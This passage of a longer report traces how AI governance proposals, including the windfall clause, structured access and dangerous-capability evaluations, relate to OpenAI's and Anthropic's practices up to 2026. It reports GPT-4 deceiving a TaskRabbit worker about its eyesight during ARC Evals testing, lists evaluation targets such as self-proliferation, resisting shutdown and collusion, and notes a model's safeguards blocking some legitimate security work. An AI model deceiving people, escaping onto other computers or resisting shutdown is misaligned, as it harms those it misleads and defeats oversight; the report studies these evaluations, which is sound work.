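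"The Windfall Clause" is less sure about how to deal with a company that simply refuses to pay. By that point the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might be able to bribe or threaten its way out. The paper suggests, among other safeguards, giving the recipients of the money access to any AI that would help the company in court.

The clause may also be hard to enforce in an ordinary court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, examines what an English court could do after a breach. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could see were "not unlikely" when they signed, and they ignore losses that are "remote speculation". A judge who doubted that the company would ever earn a windfall might therefore award very little. Nor would the court order the company to take back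 technology it had already sold to an honest buyer. A company close to a windfall could then either pay for certain or break the contract with some chance of paying nothing. For most values of that chance, it would do better to break the contract.

I think this is the most serious objection, because the clause's legal defence makes it worse. The directors need to have thought a windfall very unlikely to satisfy a Delaware court, but the recipient needs it to have been reasonably likely to get proper damages in an English court. The student suggests remedies including a panel of experts to set the damages and a clause that promises shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable, so they might order the company to hand them over.

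### Would a company want to sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company might sign the clause to win public goodwill, to attract staff, and to make governments less likely to tax or seize its profits. They had a precedent for the last motive. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from the atomic bomb project that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

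*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a different reason for signing, that the clause could make a race between companies less dangerous. It starts from an existing game-theoretic model in which companies race to build transformative AI. Each company picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

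How far a company will cut safety depends on its "enmity", meaning how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be compared with disaster. At 0 it doesn't mind losing, and at 1 losing is as bad as disaster. If the companies know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

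Now let every company promise to give away a share *p* of the prize. Let *d* measure how much the companies dislike the causes that would receive it, where 0 means that giving the money away is as good as keeping it and 1 means it is as bad as disaster. Losing to a rival now matters less, because the rival keeps less. Enmity falls to

enmity × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

If the companies promise half the prize (*p* = 0.5) to causes they mostly like (*d* = 0.2), enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. The prize is worth 10% less to the winner, which doesn't value the donations quite as much as the money. But the winner is much more likely to survive, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65.

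Bova and colleagues found that companies gain from promising a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, and gain more when the race is more dangerous. They also found that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want to weaken it.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that courts can enforce it. A company with a large enough lead would choose full safety anyway, so it would gain nothing from the clause. The model gives closely matched rivals a reason to sign together, but not a reason for OpenAI or Anthropic to sign alone.

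### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's profit cap, the closest any lab has come to a windfall clause, is older than the 2020 report. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up what it called a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. Karnofsky was still on the nonprofit's board.

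Like the windfall clause, OpenAI's profit cap was an advance commitment about extreme profits, and it was written into the company's agreements with investors. It was stricter in some ways, because the caps could take effect at profits far below 1% of gross world product, and the nonprofit would then receive everything above them rather than 20% or 50%. However, the money would go to OpenAI's own parent, and no outside body had a contractual right to it. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent and listed it as a possible variant of their clause.

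The cap changed over time. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor, and by 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying it was in "single digits". According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, the caps were also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. OpenAI had not confirmed the planned increase.

In 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would remove its cap on investors' returns. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". This may be a fair reason to drop a cap that would limit returns even in a crowded market, but it is a poor reason to reject a windfall clause, which would cost OpenAI nothing unless it became dominant.

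OpenAI finished the restructuring in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's new stake at about $130 billion and said the nonprofit would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. It owns 26%, and investors can earn unlimited returns (*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*). Microsoft owns 27%, valued at around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

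The Foundation may be better off under the new arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, because it owns valuable shares now and doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps. It is much worse off in the extreme case the windfall clause was meant to cover. Suppose an investor put in $1 billion with a cap of ten times, and the stake earned $100 billion. The investor keeps all of it with ordinary shares, whereas $90 billion would have gone to the nonprofit under the cap.

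The cap lasted six and a half years. OpenAI removed it by renegotiating the terms with its investors, its own nonprofit and two state attorneys general. It did not move profits to subsidiaries or sell its technology, which O'Keefe and colleagues had worried companies might do. A windfall clause would have been harder to remove by renegotiation, because an outside recipient would have had to agree.

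### What the labs offered in 2026

Anthropic announced the largest corporate commitment in October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. It said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or give money to "specific populations", and that it would not pay for lobbying. Anthropic had said little about who would benefit or how it would choose them.

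By late November the fund held 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the price at which it first sold shares. This resembles the variant in which a company issues shares to a nonprofit as its market value grows. The possible total is unclear. A tenfold rise in value would add 10% of the company if the board measures each 50% step from the one before, or 36% if it measures every step from the original baseline. Anthropic has said it will publish more about these milestones.

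The fund differs from a windfall clause in two ways. The board may add shares, but nothing reported so far obliges it to. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so no independent recipient could take Anthropic to court. However, the fund already has its shares, whereas a windfall clause with the 2020 brackets would produce nothing until a company's annual profits passed 0.1% of GWP, which is now more than $100 billion.

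Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the first sale. In its filings for the sale, Anthropic called these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees have also pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they give. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, has promised SpaceX shares to children across America, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026).

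OpenAI has put more emphasis on public policy. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", according to *Wind of Change*, an unsigned essay. AI companies would voluntarily give shares to a government-run fund, which would pay dividends to American citizens. Anthropic had earlier suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Each of these funds would benefit the citizens of only one country, the limitation that led O'Keefe and colleagues to prefer a contract. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* also presented work by outside groups, including a Tax Foundation study of how to tax an economy in which AI earns more of the income, but supporting this research doesn't commit OpenAI to paying such a tax.

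| Arrangement | When money or shares are due | Recipient | Binding in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposed 2020) | Profits pass a share of GWP | Independent body, for people worldwide | Yes, by contract |
| OpenAI's cap (2019–2025) | An investor's return passes its cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes, but OpenAI renegotiated it |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake (2025) | Now, with more at a valuation milestone | OpenAI's nonprofit | Shares already transferred |
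| Anthropic's fund (2026) | Now, with possible additions as its value rises | Company owned by Anthropic | Initial shares transferred; additions up to the board |
| Anthropic founders' pledges (2026) | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (proposed 2026) | When companies choose to give shares | American citizens | No |

### The Windfall Trust

One of the three recipients that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched now exists, at least in name. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology and had helped fund the 2020 report, began designing a Windfall Trust that would pay everyone an income, starting with the poorest. By late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova said that companies would promise the money through a windfall clause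 and the trust would manage it.

No company has made that promise, and the trust, which was originally meant to receive windfall payments, has taken on broader work. Its newsletter, by Deric Cheng, describes it as a nonprofit "dedicated to guiding society through the AI economic transition". OpenAI included the trust's plan for national working groups on economic policy among the projects it presented. OpenAI is therefore promoting the trust's work, though it has not agreed to make windfall payments.

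GovAI has also moved on to the wider question of how countries might share the benefits of advanced AI, which Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025) considered in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

### Applying the five tests

OpenAI's cap, the case where timing matters most, came before the 2020 report, so the report can't have caused it. Bostrom's book came out five years before the cap and could have influenced it, but OpenAI didn't mention the book in its 2019 announcement. It explained the structure as a way to raise billions of dollars while still serving its mission. The Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation's extra shares came after the report.

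The labs' arrangements don't match the text of the proposal either. None uses a share of gross world product, the proposal's brackets or an independent recipient with a right to sue. The closest match is giving a nonprofit more shares as a company's value rises, but the resemblance is general, and companies have long tied share grants to performance.

OpenAI employed both O'Keefe and Leung, who co-wrote "The Windfall Clause", but that was not enough to get the idea adopted. The company never signed the clause, and it later removed its cap on investors' returns.

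The clearest acknowledgement of influence comes from O'Keefe and colleagues rather than from a lab, as they cited OpenAI's cap as a precedent for their clause. OpenAI does know of the Windfall Trust, which grew out of the idea, because it has supported the trust's working groups.

These commitments also have many other possible sources. Google promised about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation when it went public in 2004, which is close to what Anthropic did. Bill Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, is an obvious model for the Anthropic founders. The labs also had pressing reasons of their own to look generous. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic was preparing for a record share sale while the public was becoming more hostile to AI.

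O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted that kind of pressure. They expected companies to make commitments to win goodwill and head off political trouble, and by 2026 companies were doing so. But the researchers seem to have overestimated how much a company would have to give up for that goodwill. Anthropic's founders, for example, got headlines about $112 billion for a pledge they can withdraw.

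## Did structured access begin as a research idea or as a business practice?

Unlike the windfall clause, structured access is part of the labs' daily practice. When people ask ChatGPT or Claude a question, they use a model through an interface, while the company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on its own servers. When Brundage and colleagues wrote about this arrangement as a safety measure in 2018, they noted that companies were already selling AI services this way. If the research influenced the labs, it probably affected how they used the arrangement and whom they gave access.

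### A commercial template

Some commercial AI services let customers send in a text, for example, and learn whether it was positive or negative without seeing the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether such services could be a template for sharing AI more safely, an idea they called central access licensing. The provider could limit the speed of use, so that a criminal couldn't cheaply send personalised phishing emails in bulk. It could also ban malicious uses in its terms, which would give it a clear basis for legal action.

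They proposed this as a subject for research and listed doubts about it. A provider might be unable to tell malicious uses from harmless ones. A determined user might reconstruct the model by sending it enough queries. Well-meaning researchers would also lose access to the underlying technology. The arrangement would achieve little if people without access could soon build the same thing themselves.

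The 2018 report also suggested sharing the most hazardous capabilities only with organisations that met certain criteria. For example, trusted organisations could use AI for offensive hacking to find vulnerabilities, but the same AI would do harm if it were shared more widely. To qualify, organisations might have to show that they had good security routines, or agree to random inspections by one another or by an outside agency. Brundage and colleagues compared this arrangement to the centres through which companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks.

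They also warned that nobody should use fears of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than necessary, "for instance, when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They wanted anyone who restricted openness to give their reasons publicly, so that others could judge those reasons. OpenAI has mostly done this, which makes its motives easier to trace.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI faced the problem a year later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights), trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training code and the data. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate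 abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

In February OpenAI had announced no plan to publish the larger versions. In May it adopted staged release and a scheme for sharing the unpublished versions with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
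|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey in which OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. In earlier Cornell research, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show.

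Three other institutions took part. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on texts they chose) and got it to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect the model's writing, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. OpenAI also built its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

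When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said that the last increase in size had raised the credibility score only slightly, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The small rise is odd reassurance, because it means the version published in August was almost as convincing as the one OpenAI was still holding back. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is also hard to interpret. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

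Other groups also developed the technology during those nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Some developers followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI, which held back the large versions of its text generator, Grover. Others objected to the whole approach. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and planned to publish it in defiance, but he later decided not to.

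MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinions were still divided in August. Vanya Cohen, who had made an open-source recreation of GPT-2, argued that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had written. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to replicate for staged release to be much use, but that it might set a precedent. Peter Eckersley, who had co-written the 2018 report and since moved to the Partnership on AI, called it a useful experiment. His former employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), had criticised OpenAI in February for a poor release strategy, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

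Besides Eckersley, several people who wrote the 2018 report were connected to the release. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the report, were three of the seven people who signed the February announcement. The announcement also thanks two more of the report's co-authors, Allan Dafoe and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, for comments on a draft. Brundage and Clark later co-wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the experiment. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the 2018 report's lead author was "heavily involved" in the decision.

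### GPT-3 and the interface

OpenAI abandoned staged release with its next large model. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this instead of publishing the model:

1. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
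2. The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have made use of published copies, whereas smaller ones could afford an API.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off access, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model.

The order may not reflect importance, but money was a pressing concern. OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company only fifteen months earlier, and the API was its first product.

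The safety reason had practical effects. OpenAI started with a private trial, approved customers individually and reviewed every application before it went live, whereas a company interested only in revenue would have let in as many paying customers as its servers could handle. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was and what the customer would do about misuse. It was particularly wary of products that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and it preferred those with a narrow topic, a length limit or a human checking the output. Some of this caution also made commercial sense, since a scandal could have ruined a young product. But OpenAI explicitly contrasted the new controls with its release of GPT-2, when it had worried about misuse but knew it could do little once the model was public.

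### Shevlane's theory

The practice of structured access came before the name. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used GPT-3 as an early example and acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. His theory therefore can't have caused the practice, but it explained what the practice could achieve and where GPT-3's version fell short.

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy and study, and a tool, which they can use. A developer who publishes a model gives away both, while one who offers an interface lets people use the tool in certain ways and keeps the information.

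To make this safe, the developer needs *use controls*, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as a filter that blocks certain kinds of output, and others are procedures. For example, a developer who didn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but could also vet users and turn away those who wanted it for that purpose.

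Use controls don't work if people can get round them by retraining the model or building a copy without the restrictions, so the developer also needs *modification and reproduction controls*. The developer can keep the weights private and guard the servers against theft. It can also set a quota on queries, because someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can train an imitation on them.

Developers had often tried to manage risk by publishing some information about a model and withholding the rest. Shevlane thinks this can't work, because anyone with enough information to use a model can use it for anything, including harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Determined users could find a substitute online, while everyone else was left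 with a model they couldn't use. Developers also can't take information back if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, and the people who receive the information may pass it on.

For similar reasons, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Its smaller versions were less dangerous only because they were worse at everything, and OpenAI had no control over them after publishing them.

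Structured access can in principle work for models that run on a user's machine. Researchers have designed models that stop working if someone alters their weights, and others that perform well only with a secret key. But Shevlane thinks control is much easier when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can watch how people use it, change the rules, and give some users more access than others. He gives the example of a chatbot built on GPT-3 that answers only mathematics questions. Its builder puts a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one where the chatbot declines to discuss politics, and GPT-3 continues in the same way. Because every prompt passes through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could notice if the builder later dropped the restriction.

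Shevlane also wanted labs to open up more than OpenAI had. Shevlane's summary for GovAI, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers would get. Researchers might send in code for the lab to run on a model and get back the results without holding the weights, or study versions saved earlier in the model's training.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a developer with a product to sell a great deal of power over who can use AI. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol, or labs could hand the decisions to a neutral body. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford, had similarly proposed that a neutral board choose who got early access in a staged release, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing their access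 if they published something unflattering.

Shevlane also doubts that publishing models would spread power as widely as people assume. Publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it, and those who already have power may gain the most. Making handcuffs widely available, for example, mainly helps the police, because they have legal permission to arrest people. Similarly, an employee is in no position to run AI surveillance on the boss.

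This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but it does not justify leaving the choice to companies. Shevlane's defence of structured access depends on the outside rules or the neutral body, but when he wrote, OpenAI was deciding for itself what people could do with GPT-3.

### The dispute over open weights

Howard had set out a case for publishing GPT-2 based on the cost of copying it. He guessed that someone could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. That was too much for a small organisation but easily affordable for a foreign government that wanted to sway an election. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the most dangerous attackers, and it would keep the model from many people who might build defences. Howard also saw a case for delay, and he ended up undecided. Security researchers normally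 give others time to prepare before they publish a flaw, and he did not want AI developers to skip that step.

His argument is weaker for the most capable models today. By 2024 OpenAI was writing about models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is more than nearly all attackers can afford. Withholding such a model keeps out many more bad actors than withholding GPT-2 could, but it also makes everyone else more dependent on the lab.

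OpenAI (2024) explained its position to a US government agency that had asked for comments on open weights. It accepted much of the case for openness, acknowledging that academics can study the inside of an open model, people can run it on their own devices, and developers can adapt it. OpenAI had itself published the weights of some models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it also said that keeping control of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had allowed it, together with Microsoft, to find state-backed hackers using the models and disrupt their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI's involvement.

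This is good evidence that an interface helps a developer detect misuse. It's weaker evidence that detection prevented much harm, because hackers who lose one model can switch to another. Cutting off a user does the most good when nothing comparable is available elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2018 whether the provider's lead over everyone else would be large enough.

A developer can also lose control of access to a model without choosing to. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

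OpenAI proposed that developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks before any kind of release, but it did not ask the agency to restrict open weights. Tests of an open model would include attempts to make it more harmful, since users can retrain it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI also expected frontier capabilities to spread widely eventually, and suggested giving the operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could prepare.

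In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger one to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, much as it had recommended the year before. It kept its strongest models behind an interface. OpenAI evidently doesn't object to open weights in principle. It will publish a model if it thinks the risk is low and it can afford to give the model away, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it kept a particular model private for safety reasons, commercial reasons, or both.

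### Tiered access in 2026

In 2026 the labs began to draw much finer distinctions about who could use their models, mainly because the models had become so good at hacking. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) reported that these included roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of that class widely once it had better safeguards.

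In June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, blocked some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model. Anthropic acknowledged that these restrictions would also catch some legitimate security work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic at first limited it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

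In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argued that the risk is greatest when users can give the model instructions directly, and much lower when they receive only a particular result, such as a patch for a flaw. Claude Security, a service that scans a company's code, therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Shevlane had separated use of a tool from the information needed to copy it, and Anthropic went further by giving customers only the tool's output.

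The current versions work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, while Fable is available to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page announces that Glasswing is being extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

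OpenAI has a similar system for cybersecurity. It vets researchers and organisations, and those it approves can use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

| Part of Shevlane's scheme | GPT-3 in 2020 | Claude Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | Yes | Yes |
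| Vetting of users | OpenAI approved customers | Anthropic verifies organisations |
| Limits on purpose | OpenAI reviewed each application | Mainly cyberdefence and life sciences |
| Monitoring | OpenAI could end access after misuse | Anthropic and its partners have measures against abuse |
| Different access for different users | A small academic programme alongside paying customers | Mythos for verified organisations, Fable for the public |
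| Decisions by a neutral body | No | No |

The labs still choose most of their users, although the US government works with Anthropic on Glasswing and restricted some releases itself in 2026. Axios called the labs "kingmakers" because access to the best models had become a competitive advantage for security companies, which spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that this arrangement appeals to the labs because they can sell a dangerous model to approved customers while keeping it from everyone else.

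### How each release fares on the five tests

GPT-2 offers the best evidence that the research made a difference. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons, and a year later OpenAI did so, in an announcement that three of them co-wrote. Withholding the model brought in no revenue and annoyed many academics. Some suspected a publicity stunt, which is possible. OpenAI also had other precedents. In its announcement, it cited long-running debates over what to publish in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and its own 2018 charter, in which it predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons. Their 2018 report also didn't suggest releasing a model in order of size. Still, the custom in AI was to publish, and OpenAI might well have followed it if Brundage and Clark had worked somewhere else.

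By Shevlane's definition, though, GPT-3 was structured access and GPT-2 was not. The best explanation for OpenAI's approach to GPT-3 is probably commercial. OpenAI needed income, and software companies had been renting out their programs over the internet for years. Brundage and colleagues had themselves taken the idea from such services. Brundage and Clark were still at OpenAI in 2020 and could plausibly have shaped the rules for customers, which resemble the limits and conditions in their report. It's much less likely that OpenAI needed them to come up with the idea of selling access.

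The cybersecurity programmes of 2026 match the 2018 report more closely. Project Glasswing gives trusted organisations a model with powerful hacking abilities so they can find vulnerabilities, which is almost exactly the example in the report. Two of Anthropic's founders, Clark and Amodei, had signed the report. But long before it appeared, people in the security industry who discovered a flaw commonly told those who could fix it before telling everyone else, and Brundage and colleagues cited this practice as a model. A security team could therefore have designed Glasswing without having heard of the report.

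The companies give the research little credit. OpenAI's announcement of its API and Anthropic's August account of its access programmes mention no governance research. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI traces its approach to its own experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The researchers gave the companies more credit, with Brundage and colleagues pointing to existing commercial services and Shevlane to GPT-3.

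The parts of the proposal that the labs took up were also useful to them as businesses. Private weights, approved customers and the power to cut someone off all help a company sell access and protect its technology. OpenAI could also charge for some of the deeper access that Shevlane welcomed, such as letting users fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data. His suggestion that a neutral body should decide who gets access would have taken control over customers away from the labs, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted it.

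## How did dangerous-capability evaluations become company rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous capabilities and have published rules about what to do with the results. Offering a model through an interface earns a lab money, but this testing costs money, can delay a release, and may produce evidence that the lab's own product is dangerous. Anthropic has named the outside researchers whose ideas it used, so their influence is easier to trace here than it was for structured access.

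### What the May 2023 paper asked for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, argued that developers should test their models for extreme risks. It defined these as risks that could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or cause disruption as severe as a war between states. Developers already tested for bias, toxic language and false statements, but mostly not for harm on this scale.

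Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities to look for: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and "self-proliferation", which means escaping onto other computers and earning the money to keep running there. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do, looking for signs that it pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems.

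A developer needs to test both capabilities and alignment because a model that could help build a weapon, but always refuses to, is still dangerous if someone finds a way past the refusals. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had bad goals of its own. They expected alignment to be harder to test than capabilities. For example, a chatbot may say it doesn't mind being shut down, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

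The results were meant to affect four decisions, starting with whether to train a model. A developer would test smaller models for warning signs before a large training run, repeat the tests during the run, and pause if the results were bad enough. It could then look for the cause, change its methods or settle for a weaker model. It would give outside researchers and auditors time with the model before release, then release it first to a small group of users. The results would also determine how tightly it guarded the model against thieves, its own staff and the model itself. Finally, it would report its findings to other labs, regulators and the public, though it might leave out details that could help an attacker.

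Shevlane and colleagues wanted "sufficiently concerning" results to delay or pause training, but they did not specify what score would be concerning enough or list the safeguards that would let training resume.

### Earlier tests, and the group that ran them

Labs were already running tests like these, which grew partly out of the red teaming that Brundage and colleagues had recommended exploring in 2018. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower than red teaming because the testers decide in advance which ability to look for and try to measure how much of it the model has.

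The best-known early example came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves before their wider release. In one exercise, GPT-4 wrote messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and pretended to have poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 could not yet spread by itself. OpenAI and its red team also tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals.

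Meanwhile, Google DeepMind was testing models' ability to manipulate people with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

What the labs still lacked was a rule. OpenAI had not announced in advance which result would have stopped the release of GPT-4.

### Responsible scaling policies

ARC Evals proposed such a rule. It became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September, the team described a document in which a developer would answer five questions:

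- Which abilities would make it unsafe to go on building more capable models?
- Which safeguards would be enough to contain those abilities?
- How will the developer test for early warning signs?
- Will it pause if an ability arrives before the safeguards do?
- How can outsiders check that it is keeping its word?

For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide someone through making a bioweapon needs protection against both misuse and theft. If users could still get that help from the model, the developer wouldn't deploy it, even to its own staff. If thieves could still steal the model, the developer would secure it as well as possible and stop developing others with the same ability.

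METR hoped such policies would appeal to both people who wanted a moratorium on advanced AI and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where the danger was real. METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and revised the page in October after some readers worried that METR was offering them as a substitute for law.

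METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, and METR's Chris Painter for help with framing.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. In it, Anthropic (2023) said it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked the team for "substantial advice and collaboration". Anthropic's announcement also recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework.

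Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but not enough to be useful to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving on its own. Christiano and ARC Evals advised on those tasks. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

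A test can come too late if a model improves quickly, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail while still a sixfold increase away from danger. A model that barely passed could then gain at most fourfold in effective compute before the next test, which would leave it a further 1.5-fold increase short of danger.

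Changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Jason Matheny of RAND was one of the trust's first five trustees. So was Christiano, the framework's main designer, who therefore also had a say in how Anthropic might change it.

### One threshold in practice

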